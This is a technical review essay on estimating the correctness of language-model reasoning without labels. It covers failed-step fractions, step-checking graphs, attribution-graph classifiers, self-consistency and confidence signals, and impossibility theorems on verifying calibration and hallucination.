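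For most models, shorter traces were still more often correct. Traces that devoted a smaller share of their text to checking or restating earlier work were also more often correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. The researchers suspected that long traces and frequent review both resulted from failed attempts, so they built a graph of each trace to measure those attempts directly.

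To build the graph, they prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its long reasoning mode off, to rewrite the trace in Graphviz, a text format for describing diagrams. Each node is a step, and the arrows show which step leads to which. Claude also colors the nodes that belong to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is then

FSF = (number of failed nodes) / (number of all nodes).

A trace with 16 nodes, four of them on abandoned branches, has a failed-step fraction of 0.25. Lower fractions correlated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both datasets, a more consistent pattern than for length or review. In mathematics, the correlations were clearest on harder problems, probably because a model can solve an easy problem despite an abandoned branch.

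Feng and colleagues then used FSF to choose answers to the 30 problems in AIME 2025. For each problem, they drew 64 traces and returned the one with the lowest FSF. Accuracy was roughly 5% to 13% higher than with a randomly chosen trace. Picking the shortest trace generally helped less. Claude had no reference answers and was the weakest of the models at these problems, so the gains probably didn't come from Claude solving the problems itself.

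However, a random choice is a weak baseline, and the comparison did not include a majority vote. Anyone with 64 traces can take a vote without another model call, whereas this method requires Claude to read all 64. FSF can also favor a confident mistake. If the six traces that answer 42 in the eight-sample example go straight to it, while the two correct ones each try an idea that fails before reaching 36, the rule returns 42.

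Choosing among finished traces tests only how well FSF predicts correctness, although the researchers describe this selection experiment as causal evidence. Their editing experiment comes closer to a causal test. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, cut each one off right after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue it eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted and with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

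| Model | Branch edited | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases the reasoning that follows, even after the model has backtracked. That may be right, but all of these traces were known to end in a wrong answer, so deleting any stretch of one gives the model another chance to avoid whatever went wrong. Deleting an equally long stretch of successful steps would show how much of the gain comes from removing failed attempts in particular.

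### Graphs whose steps a program can check

FSF records only that the model abandoned a branch, so it can't show whether abandoning it was a mistake. Logic puzzles allow a stricter analysis because a program can check individual steps.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used language models to convert traces on a grid puzzle called Tents into graphs of linked claims, each a single statement such as what one cell contains. They checked each claim against the rules and the solution. In a manual review of 200 links, 75.5% were fully correct, with one missing premise counted as an error.

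Their main measure, η, is meant to separate focused reasoning from diffuse reasoning. Imagine one unit of flow, divided equally among the claims that have no premises. At each claim, the flow splits equally among the claims that follow from it. Let H be the entropy of the flow's distribution over all the claims, |V| the number of claims, and |C*| the number needed to state the solution. Then

η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|).

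A high η means that a few claims carry most of the flow, as when many claims feed into a few conclusions. Direct reasoning can still have a low η. In a straight chain, where each claim leads to exactly one other, the same amount flows through every claim, so H equals log |V| and η is 0.

η was less than half as high in failed traces as in successful ones. Across traces, it had a moderate correlation with the share of claims that were correct (0.33 to 0.37, depending on the analysis) and almost none with the number of tokens (−0.05). The share of correct claims had a stronger, negative correlation with the number of claims (−0.67), which Berdoz and colleagues attribute to harder puzzles producing larger graphs. They define η for solved puzzles using the size of the known solution, so it is useful for studying reasoning but cannot estimate correctness without labels.

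*ARBOR* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) also tracks what the model has established at each point. One language model labels every step as an operation, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or closing a branch. An ordinary program applies these operations to a tree of results and open assumptions. Because the program has access to the puzzle's solution or a solver, it can check whether a step is valid and whether an abandoned branch could still have succeeded. Words such as "alternatively" can't show this. When such words were used to flag steps that gave up on a branch too early, half of the flagged steps had left a branch that was already impossible.

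One study tested Qwen3-8B on logic grids, an arithmetic game and planning problems. It compared traces of the same length on the same task to see how the odds of a wrong answer varied with each kind of failure. The odds were 2.90 times as high when the model derived a result that the established facts didn't permit. They barely changed when it abandoned a branch that could have succeeded (1.07 times) or derived the same result again (0.98 times), and they were lower when it needlessly repeated a check (0.37 times).

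Committing to an answer too early had the largest ratio, 10.12, but that ratio is partly circular because the program detects early commitment by testing whether the answer is correct. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of invalid derivations on each task, which is a more informative result.

These results suggest that invalid steps affect the final answer more than wandering does, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failed branches strongly affect it. But the results come from one small model solving puzzles. Feng and colleagues also use a different measure, the share of steps on all abandoned branches, including those that could never have succeeded.

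Four human reviewers confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as unsupported deductions. They confirmed only 9% of those flagged by a process reward model, a model trained to score reasoning steps, when it flagged the same share of the text. The comparison favors ARBOR because ARBOR uses the solutions and the reward model was designed for mathematics. Even with these advantages, ARBOR had limited room to improve on simple signals at the level of whole traces, because a trace's length and its task already separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86. ARBOR's failure counts did improve on this.

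### Comparing steps across samples

For most questions, no program can check the steps of a trace, but the trace can be compared with other samples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, draw 20 traces per question and turn each into a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them. They find the largest structure that a trace shares with each correct solution, and train a small network to recognize the steps in these shared structures. Steps outside these structures get low confidence.

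The idea is that correct solutions need certain intermediate results, even if they reach them in a different order. Correct traces typically shared about 80% of their structure with correct solutions, and incorrect ones about 40%. Across three models and three datasets, the trained network's AUROC for detecting wrong steps was between 0.58 and 0.81. The network was the best method in seven of the nine settings, but its AUROC on competition mathematics was below 0.60 for two of the models. Similarity between traces is imperfect evidence of correctness, because an unusual step can be right and several traces can make the same mistake.

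The main version uses labels on final answers to identify correct solutions. Without labels, Liu and colleagues take the traces that give the majority answer as the reference. On a dataset of questions that require several linked facts, this lowered the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.784 for a DeepSeek model and from 0.662 to 0.661 for Phi-4-reasoning, but from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only about 28% of Llama's majority traces matched the correct ones, compared with about 80% for Phi-4. In the eight-sample example, the six traces that answer 42 would be the reference, and the method would assign low confidence to steps that lead only to 36.

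### Verifying a step from the model's internal computation

An alternative is to examine the model's internal computation as it writes a step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) does this in four stages for Llama 3.1 8B, which writes short step-by-step solutions.

1. Each layer of the model contains a block called an MLP, whose activity is hard to interpret. The researchers train a substitute for each block, called a transcoder, which approximates the block's output using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and some correspond to a recognizable concept such as multiplication.
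2. For each reasoning step, an algorithm works backward from the model's output to find the features and input tokens that contributed most. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one influences another.
3. The software prunes the graph to the parts that account for most of the influence, for example 80%. It then computes summary statistics, such as the number of active features, the strength of their activity and how densely they are connected.
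4. A classifier learns from these statistics to predict whether the step is correct.

The last stage requires a label for every step in the training data. A program computed the labels for two synthetic tasks, evaluating arithmetic and Boolean expressions. For GSM8K, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its labels by hand. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of the best simpler method, such as one based on output probabilities.

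| Steps tested | Best simpler method | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Boolean | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.71 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the simpler method, and one trained on Boolean expressions did worse than chance. Training on all three tasks worked much better, so a classifier seems to learn a separate pattern of error for each task rather than a general one. Even within a task, the classifier is far from reliable. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones.

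The shape of the graph was the least important part of the signal. On arithmetic, removing the statistics on how the graph was connected lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the activity and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.883.

This method's main advantage is that it can point to a possible cause of an error. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding 7 and answered 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the signal to a highly active feature in the last layer linked to multiplication. When they reran the step with that feature set to zero, the model added 7 first and correctly answered 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening an underactive feature.

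These interventions show that the features contributed to those particular errors, but two successes are too few to estimate how often the method would find a cause. The researchers consider it too resource-intensive for routine verification and present it as a scientific instrument.

### Wrong plans with correct arithmetic

Some errors produce no false statement that a simple check could find. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) studied Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that solved 27.8% of the GSM8K test questions on its first attempt. A detector trained on labeled traces combined features of the text with checks of whether the equations in each trace were true, whether the trace used the numbers in the question, whether it computed the quantity asked for, and whether each step relied only on given or previously derived values. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.741.

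In 67.1% of the failures, the detector's parser found no false equation. Often the model had carried out a wrong plan correctly or had solved a different problem from the one asked. These two types made up 47.5% of all failures in the training data. Other traces left out a necessary intermediate result or ended too soon. The detector flagged 12% of the traces with a wrong plan, a smaller share than the 18.3% of correct traces it flagged by mistake.

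One of the test questions is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model wrote:

16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82.

All four equations are true. The trace uses every number in the question, each step builds on a known value, and the result is an amount of money, as it should be. The detector estimated a 0.581 probability that the answer was wrong, below its cut-off of 0.683, so it did not flag the answer.

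A person can tell from the question that multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense, but only by working out what the question calls for. Hegde attributes the detector's failure to the evidence it extracts, and says the failure is "not an impossibility result for all reference-free verification". The 67.1% may be specific to this model and dataset. A stronger model would probably make fewer arithmetic slips, so wrong plans could make up a larger share of its errors.

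Hegde also tested a way to get more evidence without an answer key. Software turns the equations in a trace into a formula, changes one number in the question, and compares the formula's prediction with the model's answer to the new question. If the eggs cost $5 instead of $2, the formula from the trace predicts 5 × 41 = 205. The model answered 450, so the test counted against the trace. (The correct answer to the new question is 45.)

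This test was possible for 847 traces with a readable answer, of which 31.6% were correct. Among those where the prediction matched the new answer, 60.6% were correct. The test flagged 81.4% of the traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, but it also flagged 45.5% of the correct traces, partly because the model often got the changed question wrong. A wrong answer can also pass the test. If the model had used the same mistaken plan for the $5 eggs, it would have answered 205, as the formula predicted.

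## Do these methods measure the same thing?

Votes, confidence scores and features of a trace look like very different instruments, but most of them estimate a single quantity. Let Z be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let E be the evidence a system has observed without a label. The target is

P(Z = 1 | E).

E is the list of final answers in self-consistency, the token probabilities along a trace in DeepConf, the model's hidden states in a probe, and a graph of steps in the failed-step fraction. Adaptive-Consistency fits less well because it estimates whether the leading answer is stable, not whether it is correct.

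The formula alone proves little, because any judgment of correctness could take this form. But it does explain how two signals can give different probabilities for the same answer and both be calibrated, since they condition on different evidence. It also shows that the probability from combining two signals depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose half of all answers are right, and that an answer's agreement and its confidence each imply a 0.75 chance of being right. If the two signals are independent given whether the answer is right, each multiplies the odds by three, and the combined odds of 9 to 1 give a probability of 0.9. If confidence adds no information beyond agreement, the probability stays at 0.75.

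### How separate were the lines of work?

Citations are a rough test of whether researchers in one line of work knew about another. A citation shows that they did, but they may also have known about work they didn't cite.

In 2025, papers on these methods rarely cited one another. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) proposed the spread of a model's answers as a sign of unreliability but cites no work on confidence estimation or adaptive stopping. *Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Otth, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) presented a related technique three months later without citing it. By May 2026, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cited self-consistency, Adaptive-Consistency, DeepConf, hidden-state probes and the failed-step fraction. But Althoubi, who tested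 confidence-weighted voting at length in September 2026, cites neither DeepConf nor Adaptive-Consistency.

Still, these methods developed from one idea. Hammoud, Iwase and Althoubi all start from the 2022 self-consistency paper, Otth and colleagues use majority voting as a baseline, and all four groups test on AIME. The lines of work then proceeded with little contact, and some have since merged. Their agreement that stable answers tend to be correct is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had started from unrelated ideas.

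### Cutting a trace partway

Several groups arrived at much the same experiment, which is to stop a trace partway and see where the model goes from there.

Hammoud and colleagues have the model write one trace, always taking the most probable token. Software splits the trace wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" suggests a change of direction. The model then completes the solution from the end of each piece, and the most common resulting answer replaces the original.

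With seven open models, this raised accuracy by up to 13.3 points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025, or four and three problems out of 30. The answers also varied less, on average, when the original answer was right. Two settings lost one or two problems. (The paper states that the original answer was never right when the most frequent one was wrong, but accuracy can't fall without such a case.)

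The method needs a new completion for every cut, but the baseline was one answer from one trace. The limit of 8,192 new tokens also applied to each call separately, so a completion from a late cut could run well past the point where the original trace had to end. Some of the gain may come from those extra tokens. When Iwase and colleagues compared the method with plain voting using equal compute, it gave no consistent improvement.

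Otth and colleagues cut much earlier, after 32 tokens. The model writes 8 or 16 openings of that length, software adds up each opening's token log-probabilities, and the model continues only the opening with the highest total. Because all the openings have the same length, the total doesn't penalize longer text.

They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on five datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Seconds per question |
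|---|---|---|
| One trace | 47.3% | 10.7 |
| Best of 16 openings, then one trace | 50.1% | 18.9 |
| Vote over 4 traces | 50.5% | 42.7 |
| Vote over 8 traces | 51.1% | 85.4 |
| Most probable of 16 full traces | 42.2% | 170.9 |

Choosing an opening took little compute for the accuracy it gained, but most of the gain came from competitions with few problems. The number of AIME 2024 problems solved rose from three to five, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 73.6% to 73.4%. The openings in the paper's example mostly restate the question and don't yet contain an answer to judge, so confidence at this point can only predict which opening will lead to a correct one.

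Iwase and colleagues instead let every trace finish, cut it after 75% of its tokens, and have the model regenerate the rest once. If the model reaches the same answer, that answer gets a full vote; otherwise the old and new answers each get a fraction of a vote, one eighth in the strongest version. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reproduced its right answers 66.0% of the time and its wrong ones 22.3%. Right answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks.

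The effect on a vote is easy to derive when a question has only two possible answers. A trace whose answer changes adds equally to both, so only the reproduced answers matter. Let p be the probability that a sample is right, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers return. With enough samples, the correct answer wins if

p · r_C > (1 − p) · r_W, or p > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

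With the rates above, the threshold is 0.253 instead of the usual 0.5. A correct answer with probability 0.3 would win, but if 36 has a true probability of 0.25, it would narrowly lose to 42. But average rates are too optimistic for hard questions, because r_C falls as questions get harder and r_W changes much less.

If the regenerated answer were just a fresh sample, r_C would be p, r_W would be 1 − p, and the threshold would return to 0.5. So in this two-answer case, any advantage over plain voting must come from the part of the trace that the method keeps.

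Within single problems, this signal had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80 and beat five confidence scores in 15 of the 20 combinations. That comparison did not include agreement with a fresh sample, which would have shown how much the cut contributes. The clearest evidence that the signals can differ comes from Ministral-3-14B. DeepConf's tail confidence had an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.42 on that model's traces, meaning that wrong traces usually had the higher confidence, while the new signal reached 0.65 to 0.76 on the same traces.

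Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens were needed to reach 99% of the improvement that plain voting eventually brings over a single sample. They report that their weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and up to 21 times fewer. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, plain voting reached 90% of that improvement with 107,000 tokens but needed 2.5 million to reach 99%. The weighted vote used about half as many tokens to reach the 90% target and about 95% fewer to reach the 99% target, so the largest saving applies to the last 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

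### Trained confidence falls back on consistency

Confidence and agreement overlap partly because both depend on the probabilities a model assigns to its responses. If a model gives one complete response a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten samples will be that response, whether or not it is right. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on mathematics. Only some of its highly confident answers were correct, and drawing more samples was likely to repeat the wrong ones.

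Training a model to predict its own accuracy might separate the two. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested this with ten open models. They used multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without any written reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave the correct option. Its consistency was

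1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the M options. If a model gives 42 a probability of 0.75, 36 a probability of 0.25 and two other options zero, its accuracy is 0.25 and its consistency is 0.59. If it puts everything on 42, its accuracy is 0 and its consistency is 1.

The researchers trained each model, with a probe on its last layer, to predict its accuracy before answering, and tested it on topics held out of training. The trained confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for untrained models' stated confidence. But whether it followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, it was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

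The difference seems to come from how similar the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while medical test topics such as ophthalmology were new. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets, whereas its tracking of accuracy developed later and did not carry over.

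This outcome is reasonable given the formula. A predictor that can't tell which option is right can at best report the average accuracy of equally consistent answers. It will therefore be far too confident on questions where the model reliably picks the same wrong option, as Yax and colleagues found. They suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

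Their experiment covered small models and factual recall, so its result may not apply to long reasoning. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence predictors trained on 25 to 500 examples transferred reliably to another dataset in the same domain. This is compatible with Yax and colleagues' result, since either kind of tracking could transfer between similar datasets.

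### Two attempts to combine signals

If signals overlap only partly, combining them should work better than using the best one alone. Stated confidence and agreement worked better together in Del and colleagues' experiments, but two attempts to learn a combination of more signals seem to have produced conflicting results.

One is the six-signal formula that Althoubi also tried as a vote weight. It was fitted to labeled answers from MATH-500. Over all five benchmarks, it separated right from wrong answers slightly better than agreement alone, by 0.0118 on average. On the four benchmarks not used in the fitting, the average difference was −0.0003, and the formula did worse than agreement alone for five of the eight models.

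Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a ranker that beat plain voting. With 99 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose in relative terms by 6.8% on PopQA (questions about often obscure facts), 8.0% on HotpotQA (questions that need several linked facts) and 3.6% on MATH-500. On PopQA, where accuracy was around 35%, the gain was about two percentage points.

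| | Althoubi | Marina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A probe, token entropy, log-probability, trace length, agreement, hedging words | Vote share, answer length, closeness in meaning to the other answers, coherence of steps, steps shared between traces |
| Method | A linear formula | Decision trees, which can use interactions between features |
| What it learns | To separate right answers from wrong ones | To order the candidate answers to one question |
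| Source of labels | MATH-500 only | The training questions of each benchmark |
| Baseline | Agreement as a score | Majority voting |

The source of the labels is the difference that best explains the conflicting results, because the ranker also transferred poorly. Its accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over different numbers of samples, was 59.8% after training on that benchmark, but 52.4% after training on PopQA and 49.9% after training on HotpotQA. The reported gains imply that plain voting averaged about 57%, so the rankers trained on PopQA and HotpotQA did worse than plain voting. A ranker trained on one of these two question-answering sets kept part of its gain on the other. Both studies therefore suggest that a learned combination helps mainly on questions like those it was trained on.

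Some of the ranker's features also reuse the vote counts. The ranker measures how close an answer is in meaning to the center of all the answers, with each answer weighted by its votes. For a question about who wrote the novel *Intensity*, the wrong answer, Stephen King, had the most votes (47) and was closest to the center. The correct answer, Dean Koontz, had 42 votes and was second closest.

An experiment that removed features also suggests that vote share and the count of shared steps overlap. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 1.5% without vote share and barely changed without the count of shared steps, but it fell by 5.7% without both. Marina and colleagues take this as evidence that the features complement each other. Redundancy is a more natural explanation, since most of the loss appears only when neither feature is there to replace the other. The count includes shared steps from every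 trace that gives an answer, so it tends to grow with the number of votes for that answer.

### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Overlap between methods is most harmful when all the samples are wrong in the same way. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable response is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise. This classification depends on the number of samples, because a wrong answer with probability 0.95 would appear in all 15 samples only 46% of the time.

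They tested error detectors on four models and two sets of short factual questions, one about science and one about trivia. Each test mixed correct answers with only one of the two kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings across samples) | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
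| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus a second model's | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result in the first row almost follows from the definition of a self-consistent error. When all the samples agree, their entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a self-consistent error can tie with a correct answer but can't look more uncertain. If 90% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't count votes, and they were still worse at detecting self-consistent errors than other errors.

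Regenerating from a cut offers little protection either. In the inequality above, a correct answer that never appears has p = 0, so it cannot win, whatever its reproduction rate.

Larger models don't appear to solve the problem. Across Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. None of these were reasoning models, but Althoubi's finding that long reasoning concentrates wrong answers gives some reason to expect the same problem in reasoning models.

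Tan and colleagues tested a remedy that adds evidence from a second model. The second model reads the question and the answer, and a probe on its hidden states produces an error score. The system then takes a weighted average of this score and the score from the probe on the original model. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The method needs labeled data to train both probes and to set the weight.

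The second model helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

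## Can a model's outputs alone ever establish correctness?

Tan and colleagues got useful evidence from a second model, but they needed labeled answers to learn how much weight to give it. Suppose a system has no labels, only the eight traces from the earlier example, their token probabilities, and any number of further samples. The correct answer could be 42 or 36. If the model would behave identically in either case, nothing it produces can show which answer is correct.

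### The two-worlds theorem

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) formalizes this idea as a theorem about estimating the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

1. A model's observable behavior depends only on the questions and on its weights. This covers its answers, its confidences and any other signal that software computes from the model, including hidden states and repeated samples.
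2. The accuracy η(p) of the answers with confidence p depends on what is true, and so does the calibration gap Δ(p) = η(p) − p. A different assignment of truth changes Δ and leaves everything in step 1 as it was.
3. Consider two worlds. In one, Δ is 0 at every confidence level, so the ECE is 0. In the other, Δ is min(L, 1) at every level, so the ECE is min(L, 1). The constant L limits how fast the gap may change as confidence changes.
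4. An estimator V that uses no labels receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same number. That number must be at least min(L, 1)/2 away from one of the two true values.

The largest expected error over all permitted worlds therefore satisfies

sup E|V − ECE| ≥ min(L, 1)/2.

When L is at least 1, the bound is 1/2, no matter how many samples the estimator uses. An estimator that ignores the model and always reports 0.5 does equally well, because the ECE lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, then, using evidence from the model gives no better an estimate than a fixed guess.

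Step 3 needs correcting because, with L at least 1, accuracy in the second world would have to exceed confidence by 1, which is possible only if confidence is 0. We can fix this by choosing a second world in which every answer is wrong. A model with an average confidence of 0.9 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 if it is perfectly calibrated and 0.9 if it is always wrong, so a label-free estimator is off by at least 0.45 in one of these worlds. The corrected bound is half the average confidence, which equals Wang's 1/2 for a model that is always certain.

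Wang's stronger corollary is false. It states that even among worlds with an ECE of exactly δ, every label-free estimator errs by at least δ/2 in some world, but an estimator that always reports δ is right in all of those worlds. The proof compares a world with an ECE of δ to one with an ECE of 0, so it shows only that no estimator can be accurate in both.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the level of a model's confidence, but a signal with the wrong level can still rank answers usefully. A similar argument applies to ranking. In the earlier example with five scored answers, the AUROC was 5/6. If the correct answers were incorrect and the incorrect ones correct, the same scores would have an AUROC of 1/6. So nobody can prove from the scores alone that they rank answers well.

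Many of these signals still rank answers better than chance on labeled benchmarks, and Wang's own data are an example. On 14,042 MMLU questions, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.95 for three models. These correlations are hard to reconcile with Wang's statement that self-reported hallucination rates have "zero information-theoretic content". A signal can carry information in the actual world even if it would carry none in some other world.

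Wang also reports, as empirical support, that confidence mostly fails to predict the size of the calibration gap. I don't think this adds much, because a worst-case theorem implies nothing about typical models and the test has little power. The correlations are computed across groups of answers with similar confidence, and one of them is −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is the p-value a correlation of that size would have with only three groups.

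A more important limit is in step 2, which assumes that the truth could change while the question stays the same. That is reasonable for a question about who attended a meeting, but not for arithmetic. 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) can never equal 105, and a calculator can detect that error from the question and answer alone. Wang applies the bound to any language model that judges another from questions and answers alone, however capable the judge is, which goes too far for questions the judge can solve. The calculator is consistent with the broader point, because its verdict is independent of the model and so counts as ground truth. But it shows that a question can contain enough information to determine its answer, even when nobody has written that answer down.

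### What an assumption adds

To get a better guarantee without new labels, we have to rule out some possibilities by assumption. If the assumptions leave the expected calibration error (ECE) anywhere between a and b, and the model's outputs can't narrow that range, the midpoint is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, (b − a)/2. For example, a developer with good reason to expect an ECE between 0.05 and 0.15 can report 0.10 and be off by at most 0.05 if that range is right.

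A good reason to trust an estimate of correctness usually comes from labels on similar questions, but that similarity is an assumption. For example, the hidden-state probe trained on GSM8K was much worse calibrated on AIME. Without AIME labels, a user relying on the calibration measured on GSM8K could not have measured the change directly.

Wang similarly concludes that access to a model's weights helps only if it restricts the calibration gap to a family of curves with few parameters, and that fitting those parameters still requires labels.

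Earlier methods rely on assumptions of this kind, and their conclusions about correctness are only as reliable as those assumptions. Self-consistency assumes that correct reasoning converges more than incorrect reasoning, and CGES assumes that confidences are calibrated and errors are evenly spread. Conditional independence is an especially powerful assumption because, with enough judges, it can make their accuracies estimable from their verdicts alone.

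### Text, entropy and labeled falsehoods

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, give an argument about honesty in which a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. A model whose response depends only on the question has the same response probabilities in both cases. To be honest in both with an error rate of at most ε, it would have to report the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and decline with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε below 0.5, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no such model exists.

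The proof is valid, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the model is the same in both worlds. A model trained in the world where the study exists might have read it, and would then respond differently. The argument is strongest for facts that left no trace in the training data.

Mason and Anand also argue that a supervisor who sees only text can't reliably distinguish knowledge from plausible fabrication. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passes on. They propose showing the supervisor each token's entropy as well. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones designed to elicit fabrication. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, and no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36, because the models were usually more confident when they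 fabricated. Stated confidence did much worse here than in the results described earlier, probably because half of these questions were unanswerable.

The researchers then used each signal to select 30% of the outputs for checking and replaced any confirmed fabrication with an abstention. Accuracy rose from 75.8% without checks to 87.6% when they selected outputs by response length and 90.2% when they selected by entropy. The text alone therefore provided a useful signal, though entropy did modestly better.

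Mason and Anand describe entropy as a way around the impossibility of establishing correctness from outputs alone, but Wang's argument applies to entropy too, since it depends only on the question and the weights. Entropy helps because higher values happen to accompany fabrication on many questions. On citations, however, models wrote invented references with lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand handled citations by checking whether the cited source existed, which brought accuracy to 91.8% but required information from outside the model.

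*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an endless supply of true statements may not be enough to determine whether a model ever produces a falsehood. In the paper's setting, each possible world is a set of true statements. A detector knows the list of possible worlds, sees true statements one at a time, and can check whether the model would produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on the right verdict. The paper proves that this is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the world from the true statements, a condition that few collections of worlds satisfy.

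A small example shows how detection can fail. Suppose the true statements are either the numbers from 1 to some n or all the positive whole numbers, and the model produces every positive whole number. An adversary repeatedly shows the detector the number 1. If 1 were the only truth, the model would be producing falsehoods, so the detector must eventually report that it is. The adversary then introduces 2 and waits for the same report, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears as a truth, so the model is never wrong, but the detector reports falsehoods infinitely many times.

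(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, and say that no detector exists for it. This seems to be a slip. The smallest number shown will eventually be the one that generates the set, which identifies the world.)

Labeled falsehoods remove the difficulty. The detector can classify the model as truthful until it receives a labeled falsehood that the model would produce. If such a falsehood exists, it will eventually appear among the labels. There is no limit on how long this could take, so a developer can't use the guarantee to decide how many labels to collect.

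### When witnesses agree

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently (Lewis is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). There are so many stories a false witness could tell that several false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one. Self-consistency applies the same reasoning to a model's sampled answers.

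Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects. Each of two witnesses names the culprit with probability 0.55 and each other suspect with probability 0.05. If they testify independently and name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is

0.55² / (0.55² + 9 · 0.05²) = 0.3025/0.325 ≈ 0.93.

If the second witness copies the first, the probability is 0.55, the same as with one witness. If both guess at random, it is 0.10, the same as before either testified.

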